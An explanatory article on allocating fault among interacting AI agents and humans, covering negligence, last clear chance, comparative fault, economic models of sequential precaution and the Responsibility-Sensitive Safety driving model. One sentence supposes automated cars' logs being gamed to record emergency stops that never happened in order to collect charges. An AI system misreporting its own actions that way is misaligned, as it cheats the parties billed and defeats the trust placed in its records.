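# Allocating fault among interacting AI agents and humans

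## Negligence, comparative fault and last clear chance

Allocating fault among interacting AI agents and humans means deciding which of them acted wrongly and who bears the loss when their interaction leads to harm. For example, a self-driving car may run a red light while a human driver on the cross street, who still has time to brake, looks at a phone. Or one company's software agent may send an unauthorized payment instruction, and another company's agent may carry it out without checking it. In both examples, a rule-breaker's violation creates a danger that a responder then has to react to, and the harm would not have happened if either had acted properly.

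Such cases raise two questions: what the responder should do once the rule-breaker has created the danger, and who pays afterwards and how much. Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation from those who injured them, has dealt with both questions for more than two centuries, mostly in disputes over carts, boats, streetcars and cars. Its older doctrines tended to combine the two questions, so that whoever failed to react properly also paid for everything. Most courts now separate them. A driver who sees another car run a light still has to brake, whatever percentage of the loss a jury later assigns to each driver.

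### What a plaintiff has to prove

A party is negligent when it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone to whom it owed that care. The injured person who sues is the plaintiff, and the party sued is the defendant. In *Limones v. School District of Lee County* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court listed four elements that the plaintiff must prove: duty, breach, proximate causation and damages. Lawyers commonly split proximate causation into cause in fact and foreseeability, making five elements.

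Duty is seldom in doubt on a road, where every driver owes care to the others. Breach is the careless act or omission. A driver's breach is a cause in fact if the crash would not have happened had that driver taken care and everything else stayed the same. In the red-light example, this is true of both the driver who ran the light and the driver with the phone. Each caused the whole harm, so causation alone cannot determine how to divide the damages between them. Foreseeability limits liability to the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Damage means an actual loss, so a near miss gives nobody a claim in negligence.

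For breach there is a well-known formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Conduct is negligent if the cost of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would bring, L:

B < P × L

Schwartz (1978), in *Contributory and Comparative Negligence*, gave the example of a $100 risk to others that a $60 precaution would remove. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent because they have valued their own $60 above other people's $100. If the precaution costs $130, skipping it is not negligent, even if an accident follows. Schwartz also noted that the citation indexes showed no state court citing *Carroll Towing*. Its formula reached the courts through the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow.

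Victims also have to take care. The Restatement defines contributory negligence as conduct by which plaintiffs fall below the standard they should meet for their own protection and so help cause their own harm. Their duties differ slightly from those of defendants. *Comparative Fault to the Limits* (Bublick, 2003) points out that a draft of the third Restatement required plaintiffs, but not defendants, to take care against risks that threatened only themselves.

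An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty, be sued or pay a judgment. A court therefore has to trace its conduct to people or companies, such as the user who gave it a task, the deployer that put it into service or the developer that built the underlying model. The closest familiar case is an employer's liability for a driver's carelessness at work, but that liability rests on the negligence of the driver, a person, and software cannot be negligent. The claimant must either show negligence in a human or corporate decision, such as releasing the system without enough testing, or persuade the court to treat the system's behavior as the company's own.

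### The pole and the donkey

Most scholars trace the rule that a careless victim gets nothing to a King's Bench decision, *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). A man in Derby who was repairing his house had put a pole across part of the road, leaving another way open. The plaintiff left a public house one evening, rode into the pole at full speed and fell. There was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards, and a witness thought a slower rider could have avoided it. The jury found for the defendant, and Lord Ellenborough refused a new trial, holding that "one person being in fault will not dispense with another's using ordinary care". The plaintiff had to show both that the defendant was at fault for the obstruction and that he himself had used ordinary care. Later courts turned this into a general bar, so a victim who was 1% to blame recovered nothing from a defendant who was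 99% to blame.

It need not have gone that way. In Derby the rider's carelessness came after the homeowner's, and James, in *Last Clear Chance* (1938), observed that the same was true of the other early decisions. A much older idea, that the loss belongs to whoever did the last wrongful act, would explain them equally well. After 1810, though, the King's Bench and the Court of Common Pleas stopped attending to the order of events. In *Vanderplank v. Miller* (1828) one boat ran down another that lay at anchor with its whole crew below deck, and the judge told the jury that want of care on both sides would defeat the claim. (The jury found for the anchored boat regardless.)

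The order of events mattered again in *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the report of which Whitney reproduces. The plaintiff had fettered his donkey's forefeet and left it to graze on a highway. A wagon and three horses came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses, and killed it. Leaving the donkey there may well have been illegal, but the trial judge told the jury to find for its owner if the driver could have avoided the accident by ordinary care. They awarded him forty shillings. Defense counsel cited *Butterfield* for the proposition that nobody can sue when both sides are at fault. The Court of Exchequer disagreed, because on that view a man could justify driving over goods left on the road, or over someone asleep there.

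Lawyers came to call this the doctrine of last clear chance. Under it, a party who had the final real opportunity to avoid the harm and did not take it bears the loss, despite the other's earlier fault. The two cases are more consistent than their reputations suggest. The homeowner and the donkey's owner were the rule-breakers, the rider and the wagon driver were the responders, and in both cases the responder's side bore the loss.

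### Helpless or inattentive, seen or unseen

American courts adopted the last clear chance doctrine but disagreed about its scope. They distinguished helpless plaintiffs, who could no longer escape, from inattentive ones, who could still escape if they paid attention. They also distinguished defendants who saw the danger from those who didn't but would have if they had been careful. James surveyed the law on these combinations as of 1938.

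| Plaintiff | Defendant saw the danger | Defendant should have seen it but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Helpless | Recovers everywhere | Recovers in most states; New York and some others required that the defendant had actually discovered the danger |
| Inattentive | Recovers in most states | Usually recovers nothing; Missouri was the clearest exception |

The second Restatement follows much the same pattern. A defendant is liable to a helpless plaintiff if reasonable vigilance would have revealed an opportunity to avoid the harm and the defendant failed to use it. A defendant is liable to an inattentive plaintiff only if the defendant actually knows of the plaintiff's situation and has reason to realize that the plaintiff is not paying attention.

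Cases with an inattentive plaintiff are hard to reconcile with any theory that assigns fault by timing. James described a deaf man who walks toward a streetcar track without looking. The motorman watches him for a long time and sounds the gong, but does not realize that the man cannot hear it. The streetcar needs 40 feet to stop, while the man could stop immediately. The pedestrian therefore has the last chance to avoid the accident, yet most courts let such a plaintiff recover and cite last clear chance as the reason.

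Last clear chance was harder to apply when a defendant's own earlier negligence had left him unable to avoid the accident. Suppose that a driver does everything possible once the danger appears, but the brakes are bad because of earlier neglect. English courts held the driver liable, reasoning that a defendant who lost the chance to avoid an accident through his own negligence should be treated as if he had had it. Under this rule, a man who drove his cart drunk could not defend himself by saying that he was asleep at the critical moment. Most American courts rejected the rule because the driver had no actual chance to avoid the accident once the emergency arose. James found that the American approach led to results bordering on absurdity. In Connecticut, an inattentive pedestrian's claim could depend on whether the motorman could have acted after the pedestrian crossed the line of the streetcar's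 overhang. The owner of a slow streetcar with good brakes was therefore more likely to be held liable than the owner of a fast one with no brakes, unless the speed or lack of brakes was bad enough to count as wanton misconduct.

James argued that judges were comparing faults while denying it. Carelessness in a crisis usually looks worse than carelessness beforehand, so the last wrongdoer was a tolerable proxy for the worst one. When the last wrongdoer was not the worst, courts often stretched the rule about timing. James conceded that this was a hypothesis "not susceptible of a high degree of proof", but it explains the case of the deaf pedestrian, which the official theory does not.

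### Fault shares replace the all-or-nothing rules

Under comparative negligence, the judge or jury explicitly assigns each party a fault share, which is a percentage of responsibility for the harm. The shares add up to 100%, and the victim's compensation is reduced by the victim's own share. Britain adopted the principle in the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, under which a court reduces the damages to the extent it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility.

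The United States was late to adopt comparative negligence, but it then spread quickly. By Schwartz's count, all but seven states still had the old contributory negligence bar in 1968, and at least 32 had replaced it by the end of 1976. Motives for the change were mixed. Car insurers, for example, had long opposed it but began to support it around 1970 because they feared no-fault insurance more.

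Legislatures made most of these changes, but Florida's came from its Supreme Court in *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973). William Jones died when his car and a company truck collided. His widow sued, the trial judge refused to instruct the jury on comparative negligence, and the jury found for the defendants (Culverhouse, 1974, *Comparative Negligence*). The Supreme Court replaced the bar on recovery by negligent plaintiffs with damages reduced in proportion to their fault. It defended recovery even by a plaintiff who is mostly at fault, using the example of a plaintiff who is 80% responsible and suffers $20,000 in damage, while the defendant, 20% responsible, is unhurt. The defendant still owes 20%, or $4,000, because liability should depend on the damage a person causes, not the damage they suffer.

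When both sides are hurt, each has a claim against the other. In Culverhouse's example, the plaintiff is 60% at fault, the defendant is 40% at fault, and each has lost $10,000. The plaintiff's verdict is $4,000 and the defendant's is $6,000, so the judge offsets them and enters a single judgment of $2,000 for the defendant.

Two years later the Supreme Court of California followed Florida in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 miles per hour, an unsafe speed there, entered the intersection on a yellow light and hit the rear of her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li received nothing. The Supreme Court reversed, over a dissent arguing that a change this large should be left to the legislature.

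Both courts abolished last clear chance along with the contributory negligence bar, and the California opinion gives the reasons. The doctrine had softened a rule that denied any recovery to a slightly careless plaintiff. Without that rule, the doctrine has no purpose, and keeping it would give a plaintiff who was at fault a "windfall" of full compensation. Last clear chance was also an all-or-nothing rule. Justice O'Connell of Florida had already called it and contributory negligence "equally primitive devices", aPassage quoted by the Florida District Court of Appeal in *Jones v. Hoffman* (1973).

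The missed chance still matters. The *Li* court wrote that last clear chance was to be "subsumed" in the general process of assessing fault, so a jury can still give a high percentage of the fault to a taxi driver who had time to brake and did not. The jury weighs that fact along with the speed, the yellow light and the unsafe turn. The duty to brake is as strict as before, but a driver who ignores it now pays for a share of the loss instead of all of it.

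The American Law Institute took the same position in 2000, when its Restatement on apportionment, which Bublick quotes, abolished the special doctrines that had softened the treatment of a plaintiff's negligence. Some states nevertheless kept last clear chance after adopting fault shares, and HPY Law's *The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance* (2019) was still urging Georgia to abandon it. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, with exceptions, the District of Columbia still bar negligent plaintiffs from recovering, so last clear chance can still decide a case there. In *Dotson v. Davis* (2008), the North Carolina Court of Appeals reversed a judgment over a collision between a tractor and a dump truck because there was no evidence that the defendant had had the time and means to avoid it.

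Comparative negligence comes in two main forms. Under the pure form, which *Hoffman* and *Li* adopted, a plaintiff who is 90% at fault still recovers 10% of the damages. Under the modified form, a plaintiff whose fault reaches a threshold recovers nothing. Some states set the threshold at 50% and others just above it. Defenders of the modified form think it wrong for the party more at fault to collect from the party less at fault. The *Li* court answered that a threshold only moves the arbitrary cutoff, since a plaintiff who is 49% at fault recovers 51% of the damages and one who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Such a threshold in Wisconsin led to a long run of appeals over whether the parties were exactly equally at fault. In 2023 Florida switched to the modified form and now bars plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault.

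None of this gives a jury a method for arriving at a percentage. The *Li* court admitted that the task could be perplexing on hard facts and that jurors might be tempted to average their guesses. H2O's *Defenses*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, calls the method of comparison "far from clear", especially with several defendants in very different roles. California judges have nonetheless kept widening its use. In 1978 the Supreme Court of California extended fault shares to strict products liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. A jury there may therefore have to divide responsibility between a careless user and the maker of a faulty machine.

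### One loss under each rule

Fault shares determine how much of the loss the victim can recover. When there is more than one wrongdoer, a separate rule determines whom the victim can collect from. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole recoverable loss from any one wrongdoer, who may then claim contribution from the others for whatever it paid beyond its own share. Under several (or proportionate) liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Some American states take a middle course by dividing any uncollectible share among the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault.

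Suppose a victim suffers a $100,000 loss. The victim is 10% at fault, company A 20% and company B 70%, but B is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | A pays | Victim is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Contributory negligence, but A had the last clear chance | $100,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence, but B had the last clear chance | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
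| Comparative negligence, several liability | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative negligence, B's share spread over the others | $66,667 | $33,333 |

Under joint and several liability, A has a contribution claim against B for $70,000, which is worth nothing here. In the last row, the victim and A split B's $70,000 in the ratio of 10 to 20, which adds $23,333 to the victim's $10,000 and $46,667 to A's $20,000. Pure and modified comparative negligence give the same result because the victim's 10% share is below any threshold. If that share were 60%, the victim could recover $40,000 under the pure form and nothing under the modified form.

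If B could pay, all three comparative rules would leave $10,000 of the loss with the victim, $20,000 with A and $70,000 with B. They differ only in who bears the share of a party that cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, A pays $90,000 despite having only 20% of the fault. Under several liability, the victim bears $80,000 of the loss despite being only 10% at fault. The results are the same when B is solvent but nobody can find it, as may happen when the agent that broke the rule was running on a rented server under a false name.

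## What each party should do when one acts after the other

A rule about who pays after an accident also affects how people behave before it. Economists who study tort law treat liability as a price on carelessness. For them, the best rule minimizes the sum of what people spend on precautions and what they lose in the accidents that still happen.

When both parties choose their level of care at the same time, ordinary negligence rules work well by this measure. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) gives an example in which an accident costs the victim 100. Its probability is 15% if neither party takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. Care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2, so the total cost is lowest, at 11, when both take care. A negligent injurer would pay at least 12 on average for accidents, and therefore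 prefers to spend 3 on care. The victim then has no claim, and spends 2 to cut an expected loss of 10 to 6. Neither party can gain by being careless first, because the other has no time to react. In many accidents, however, one party acts first and the other sees what it did before deciding how to respond.

### The donkey with costs attached

In *Davies v. Mann*, a wagon hit a donkey left on the highway. Suppose that tethering the donkey away from the road costs its owner 5, slowing the wagon costs the driver 8, and the donkey is worth 100. Either precaution alone prevents the collision, and without either the collision is certain. The total cost is lowest if the owner spends 5 and the driver keeps his speed. But once the donkey is on the road, the best remaining option is for the driver to spend 8. Visscher makes the same point about car doors. It is easier for a parked driver to check the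 mirror than for all passing traffic to keep its distance, but once the door swings open, the approaching driver can avoid the crash most easily.

If contributory negligence bars the owner's claim, a driver who sees a loose donkey has no financial reason to slow. Slowing costs him 8 and killing the donkey costs him nothing. The owner can foresee this and tethers the donkey, so the rule produces the cheapest outcome as long as owners always tether their donkeys. When one doesn't, the loss is 100 instead of the 8 it would have cost the driver to slow. If 4% of owners leave their donkeys loose regardless, the average cost per encounter is 8.8, which is more than the 8 it would cost for the driver to slow at every encounter.

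Last clear chance reverses the problem. The driver now pays 100 if he hits the donkey, so he slows. The owner can foresee this too, so he saves the 5 his own precaution would cost and leaves the driver to spend 8. The donkey survives, but avoiding the accident costs 3 more than necessary, and the driver, who took care, pays the full 8.

*Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1983) states a condition under which liability rules avoid both kinds of waste: the party who acts second must act optimally if, and only if, the party who acted first did so. Contributory negligence meets this condition. The driver takes proper care only if the donkey's owner has done so, and that prospect keeps owners careful. Last clear chance fails the "only if" half because the driver must take care even when the owner was careless. The drawback of contributory negligence is that it relies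 on a threat to let the harm happen, which is tolerable when the victim is a donkey but much less so when it is a person lying in the road.

Comparative negligence mostly does not produce an intermediate result in this example. Suppose a jury would assign each side 50% of the fault if the wagon hit the donkey. The driver would owe 50, so he spends 8 to slow down. This prevents the collision, so the owner bears no loss despite his share of the fault. The same is true for any split that gives the driver more than 8% of the fault. Below 8%, the driver doesn't slow, and the owner, facing a loss of more than 92, tethers the donkey.

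Under modified comparative negligence, if a jury would put the owner above the fault threshold, his claim fails entirely and the driver again has no reason to slow, as under the old bar. Keeping last clear chance for such plaintiffs could have restored that incentive, but Abraham and White (2025), in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, point out that courts in these states abolished it for them as well. They suggest that courts may have done so because, if the doctrine had survived only above the threshold, a plaintiff who was 60% at fault could have recovered everything while one who was 40% at fault recovered only 60%.

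### Charging the first mover

In *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (1981), Donald Wittman proposed a way to keep both parties careful, called marginal cost liability. As Visscher explains it, a victim who acts first and carelessly must pay the cost of the extra care the injurer then has to take, and must bear any loss that still occurs. If the injurer fails to take that extra care, the injurer pays for the loss instead.

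In the donkey case, a driver who meets a loose donkey slows because he would otherwise owe 100, and he bills the owner 8 for slowing. Tethering costs 5, so the owner tethers. If the owner fails to tether anyway, the cost is 8 rather than 100. The charge also leads to the cheaper arrangement if slowing costs only 3, because the owner then leaves the donkey out and pays the driver. Shavell's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the owner is careful even though Wittman's driver would slow for a loose donkey.

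| Rule | Driver who sees the donkey loose | Owner who foresees this | Total cost | Total cost if the owner slips anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Does not slow | Tethers | 5 | 100 |
| Last clear chance | Slows | Leaves it loose | 8 | 8 |
| Comparative negligence, driver's share above 8% | Slows | Leaves it loose | 8 | 8 |
| Charge on the first mover | Slows | Tethers | 5 | 8 |

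The driver cannot recover the 8, because a near miss gives no claim in negligence. Wittman answered that criminal law already provides part of the remedy, since a traffic fine punishes the dangerous act whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a legislature could set the fine by the cost the act imposes on everyone who has to react. Visscher accepts this but points out that it doesn't help where the injurer has no time to respond, where the injurer moves first, or where the victim's carelessness is not an offense. For those cases Visscher proposes comparative negligence as a second-best rule, because it gives both parties reason to take care. That reasoning holds when the parties act simultaneously, but it is doubtful when the victim moves first and the injurer reliably reacts, because, as with the donkey, the reduction in damages never takes effect.

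Automated cars might make such a charge easier to administer, since they can log every time they brake for someone else's violation. They would also make it easier to abuse, because an operator who collects 8 for each emergency stop has a reason to make more of them, or to record stops that never happened.

Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a preliminary working paper that later work cites under the names Friedman and Talley, contains a different way around the collection problem. Here the maker of an automated car moves first, by deciding how many kinds of situation the car can handle, and a pedestrian or driver who meets the car has to take extra care in the rest. Ordinary damages leave the maker indifferent to the cost of that extra care. Talley's solution is to add it to the award in the cases that do end in an accident, scaled up to cover all the cases that did not:

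award = harm + (victim's cost of care ÷ probability of an accident despite that care)

If the harm is 100, the care costs 8 and accidents still happen in 4% of such encounters, the award is 100 + 200 = 300. The maker then expects to pay 12 per encounter, which equals the expected harm of 4 plus the 8 that the other party spends on care. In the model, this prospect is enough to make the maker meet the design standard, so no victim collects the larger sum. When accidents are rare, the award becomes very large relative to the harm. At a probability of 0.1%, it would be 8,100 for a harm of 100. Talley notes elsewhere in the paper that the US Supreme Court regards punitive damages as constitutionally suspect once they are about ten times the compensation, and a court might well see such an award the same way.

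### Machines that make up for other people's carelessness

Comparative negligence gives the donkey's owner some reason to take care if drivers are unreliable. Suppose one driver in five fails to notice the donkey, and juries split the loss equally when both sides are careless. Leaving the donkey loose then costs the owner 10 on average, so he tethers it. At a failure rate of one in ten, he is indifferent. If a machine that fails one time in a thousand replaces the drivers, the owner's expected loss falls to 0.05, and he has almost no reason to spend 5 on tethering. The total cost of an encounter rises from 5 to about 8.1, even though the machine is two hundred times more reliable than drivers who fail one time in five.

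Whether this is a problem depends on what the response costs. If the machine could slow down at a cost of 1 instead of 8, it would be cheaper to let donkeys roam and have the machine avoid them. In Talley's model, an extreme version of this, an automated car avoids every accident in the situations its designers anticipated, at no cost at the time. In those situations, it is best for the pedestrian to take no care, and a pedestrian who stops looking is not exploiting anyone. On real roads the response is rarely free, because hard braking delays passengers, may injure them, and forces the car behind to react.

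The dangerous situations are those the designers did not anticipate. Talley assumes that the car does nothing to avoid an accident in these situations, so the human should usually take more care than with a human driver, who would have done something. Automation then helps only if the car can handle enough situations. With the costs from Visscher's first example, an encounter costs 11 if both people take care and 14 if only the victim does, so even a car that cost nothing to design would have to handle at least 21% of situations before it improved on a human driver. The result also assumes that people can tell which kind of situation they are in. A pedestrian who has seen automated cars stop a hundred times, and has learned to expect it, will have trouble recognizing a situation in which the car will not stop.

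Talley conjectured that people would try to take advantage of self-driving cars by taking fewer precautions and relying on the cars to respond. In 2019 such cars were easy to recognize by the spinning laser sensor on the roof. In Talley's view, this helps opportunists pick their targets but also lets the law impose a special duty on people who knew a car was self-driving. Both effects weaken once makers build the sensors into the bodywork.

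Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, built a fuller model with three levels of decision. A lawmaker sets a standard of care for human drivers and another for automated cars. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors are, which fixes the care level of all its cars, and human drivers choose how attentive to be. The human drivers always know whether the other car is automated. Crashes become less likely and less severe as either party's care increases, and a given level of care costs the manufacturer less than it costs a human. The parties divide the loss from a crash by this formula, where *c* is a party's actual care and *σ* the standard set for it:

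human's share = (σ_H ÷ c_H) ÷ (σ_H ÷ c_H + σ_A ÷ c_A)

If both standards are equal and the automated car takes twice as much care as the human, the human's share is two thirds. If the lawmaker doubles the standard for the automated car, the human's share falls to one half. The formula gives both parties a share even if both exceeded their standards, which no court applying negligence would do, and it ignores who acted first.

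In the simulations with equal standards, the manufacturer keeps improving its sensors until automated cars make up about 70% of traffic. Human drivers take less and less care around automated cars as these spread, and are always less careful with them than with one another. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks because something else protects them. The total crash rate and the total cost still fall as automated cars spread. But when the manufacturer cares mostly about saving on sensors, its cars drive less carefully than humans do, human drivers have to compensate, and roads become more dangerous until automated cars reach about 40% of traffic.

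Di and colleagues conclude that well-designed liability helps to prevent moral hazard, but their results are more mixed. While humans dominate the road, the lawmaker minimizes total cost with a rule that is stricter with humans. Once automated cars make up more than half of traffic, the lowest-cost rule is stricter with the cars, and human drivers become less careful than they would be under equal standards. The lawmaker accepts this added moral hazard because care costs less for the automated cars, as in the donkey case with a slowing cost of 3.

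These results depend on parameters that were chosen to give the game a single solution, not measured. The paper compares its crash rates with real data, but it gives the rate for 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents as 0.08, when it is 0.008. More important for sequential accidents, the automated car in this model never reacts to anyone. Its level of care is set at the factory, and humans take less care because the road is safer in general, not because they expect a particular car to brake for them. Two earlier models that Di and colleagues cite are closer to how people behave on the street. Chatterjee and Davis (2013) found that drivers follow more closely and react more slowly as the proportion of automated cars rises, and Millard-Ball (2016) found that pedestrians may step out even when the car has priority.

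All of this is theory, since neither Talley nor Di and colleagues measured how people behave around automated cars on real streets. The incidents they mention, such as attacks on test cars in Arizona and online videos about how timidly the cars drive, are evidence of hostility and impatience. A proper test would compare how often people cut in front of marked and unmarked automated cars in the same places.

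### The right to assume that others will take care

If a duty to make up for other people's mistakes invites more mistakes, the obvious solution is to abolish it. Many courts have partly done so. In *McFarland v. King* (1983), which Visscher quotes, the Supreme Court of Nebraska held that a careful driver has "a right to assume that others, children and adults, will do likewise". An Italian court in 2001 left a pedestrian who had crossed on a red light to bear his own losses, because the driver who hit him was driving at a reasonable 35 kilometers per hour. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving model that the next section describes, builds a similar reliance on other people's care into software.

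Costs explain why a party may assume that others take care, and when it should stop assuming so. Suppose a wagon driver cannot see around the bends, so he would have to slow on every trip to be sure of sparing a loose donkey. Slowing costs 8 per trip, and hitting a donkey costs 100. If he meets a loose donkey on 1% of trips, slowing every time saves an average of 1 per trip, so no reasonable driver would do it. Once he can see the donkey, slowing still costs 8 but saves 100. He may therefore assume that owners tether their donkeys until he has evidence that an owner has not. The assumption is also weaker where violations are common. If donkeys wander on 10% of trips, slowing in advance costs 8 and saves an average of 10. A driver passing a school is in roughly this position.

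Two Dutch decisions that Visscher reports fit this pattern. In one, a tram driver came up behind a cyclist near a side street and rang the bell twice. The driver saw that the cyclist did not respond but assumed he would go straight on, and the cyclist turned left into the tram's path. The Dutch Supreme Court held the tram driver liable for at least half the loss, because the cyclist's mistake was not so unlikely that the driver could ignore it. In the other, a cyclist rode through a red light at full speed from behind a stopped bus and was hit by a second bus. The second bus driver owed nothing, because the driver had seen nobody and had no reason to expect anyone there. A German court in Nuremberg made a similar distinction. It found for a motorist after a cyclist failed to give way, but indicated that the result might have been different if the motorist had braked too late.

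Another German court, in Braunschweig, went further and treated an accident as unavoidable only if the highest possible care, including allowance for other people's considerable mistakes, could not have prevented it. Even when the danger was visible, courts have reached opposite results on similar facts. A Canadian court put the whole loss on a driver who ran into a truck that someone had negligently left on the highway, because the driver had the last clear chance to avoid the collision. A Lithuanian court put the whole loss on the driver who had left an unmarked combine harvester in the middle of the road.

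In Visscher's analysis, extending the duty beyond visible mistakes to possible ones leads potential victims to lower their care to the level the law requires injurers to expect. Injurers take more care to compensate, so the total cost rises and injurers bear the increase. The result is the same whether the victim acts first, the injurer acts first or both act together. Victims gain nothing by lowering their care further, because they bear the loss from mistakes too unlikely for the law to require anyone to anticipate.

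Distinguishing visible from invisible mistakes has the uncomfortable result that machines with better perception have to yield more often. An automated car with sensors on every side will notice a drifting cyclist before most drivers would, so its right to assume that the cyclist is careful ends sooner. Better perception also lets a machine do more for people who have stopped paying attention.

### Should it matter who gets hurt?

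In the donkey model, the order of events and the costs matter, but the identity of the victim does not. Suppose that a collision would injure the driver instead of the donkey, at the same cost of 100. Slowing now protects the driver himself. If he doesn't slow, the old rule of contributory negligence bars his claim, so he slows and the owner saves the 5. Last clear chance produced the same result when the donkey was the victim. This is a strong argument for imposing the same duties regardless of who is injured. Whoever acts second should respond, and whoever acts first should bear the cost of making that response necessary.

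Courts do not reason this way consistently. In a third Dutch case, a 19-year-old cyclist turned left without signaling just as a moped was overtaking her. The Supreme Court held that the moped driver did not have to expect such an unlikely mistake, although it had held the opposite about the cyclist who turned in front of the tram. Visscher suggests two explanations: the moped was already alongside, and this time the motorized party had suffered the loss.

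Abraham and White trace a larger asymmetry through half a dozen doctrines of American law. A defendant who misses the last chance to avoid an accident now pays a share of the loss, but in most states a plaintiff who fails to limit the damage afterward, for example by ignoring a doctor's advice, still bears the whole avoidable part. Suppose a careless driver causes a loss of 40, and the victim's refusal of treatment raises it to 100. Under this doctrine, called avoidable consequences, the victim recovers 40. If the avoidable 60 were divided equally, the victim would recover 70. Yet if a negligent third person had made the injury worse, the first driver would have remained responsible for the additional harm too.

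The American Law Institute's Restatements differ on how to treat harm that the victim could have avoided after the accident. The Restatement on apportionment applied fault shares to it, but a later draft on remedies restored the complete bar on recovering for it. In 2022 a motion to follow the apportionment approach failed by 33 votes to 36. Defenders of the bar argue that after the accident the parties no longer interact and only the victim can affect what happens next. Abraham and White reply that the argument applies almost as well in other situations where courts have rejected it. For example, when a wagon driver sees a donkey with its feet tied, only the driver can affect what happens next. Seat belts add to the confusion because the victim's omission comes before the accident. Some states exclude evidence of the omission, others bar recovery for the injuries that a belt would have prevented,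 and others reduce the damages by the victim's share of fault.

The better arguments against symmetry concern the people involved, not the timing. Some victims cannot reasonably take more care. Dutch law almost never reduces compensation for a child under fourteen hit by a motor vehicle. Visscher defends this on economic grounds, since small children sometimes run into the road and no rule of damages will change that. Workers who become careless through years of routine are in a similar position, and their employer can rotate tasks or install a guard. Protecting these victims doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care, because the victims could have taken little more care anyway.

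Visscher's model also assumes that money can fully compensate the victim. That is true when the loss is a dead donkey, but a pedestrian also fears injury and so has a reason to look before crossing whatever the liability rule. Pedestrians should therefore be less tempted to rely on a cautious machine than a company is when it risks only an insured loss. The argument for treating the two sides alike is strongest when one company's payment software learns that another's reliably catches its errors, because neither a child's limitations nor the fear of injury is involved.

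## A rule for cars that meet a driver breaking the rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a formal interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. They worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. The duty of care requires drivers to be reasonably careful but doesn't specify how many meters to keep from the car ahead. RSS turns the duty into distances and accelerations that software can check while the car is moving.

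No car can rule out every collision. On a busy highway, a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims lower: a car should never be a cause of a collision, and it should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The model formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way when another driver fails to yield it.
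4. Take extra care where the view is blocked.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

The fifth rule resembles last clear chance, but its exact meaning depends on how the model defines a safe distance and a proper response.

### A safe distance in meters

The rear car has to leave enough room for a bad case. The front car brakes hard, the rear car takes a moment to react and may even be accelerating during that moment, and then it brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is:

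d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking allowed to the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
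| b_max | Strongest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The rear car travels 10.4 m before it starts to brake (the first two terms). By then it is moving at 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop. Subtracting the 25 m the front car needs to stop gives a minimum distance of about 43 m, or a little over two seconds of driving. Hasuo (2022), *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which reduce the distance to 34 m at the same speed.

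A similar formula gives the minimum sideways distance. It assumes that both cars drift toward each other during the response time and then stop drifting.

### Danger and the proper response

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. In RSS, a situation is dangerous when both distances are below their minimums, and the danger threshold is the moment the current danger began. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last.

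If one car is following another, the rear car may accelerate up to the limit during the response time, but must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than b_max. If the cars are side by side, each has to stop moving toward the other. A car driving straight ahead already complies, so only the drifting car has to change course.

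The proof that nobody crashes if everyone complies proceeds from one safe moment to the next. The cars cannot collide while the distance between them is safe. When it becomes unsafe, the rear car still has enough room to react and stop, because the formula for the safe distance includes that room. The cars therefore either return to a safe distance or stop without touching, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous period.

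With more than two cars, each pair produces its own limit on a car's acceleration, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. This works only because a car has no basic duty to speed up for a tailgater. If it had that duty, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

At intersections, the car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's path. But a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough room. RSS treats pedestrians who cross on red in the same way. If a pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the distance is already too short, the car is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian.

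### When the other driver does not respond

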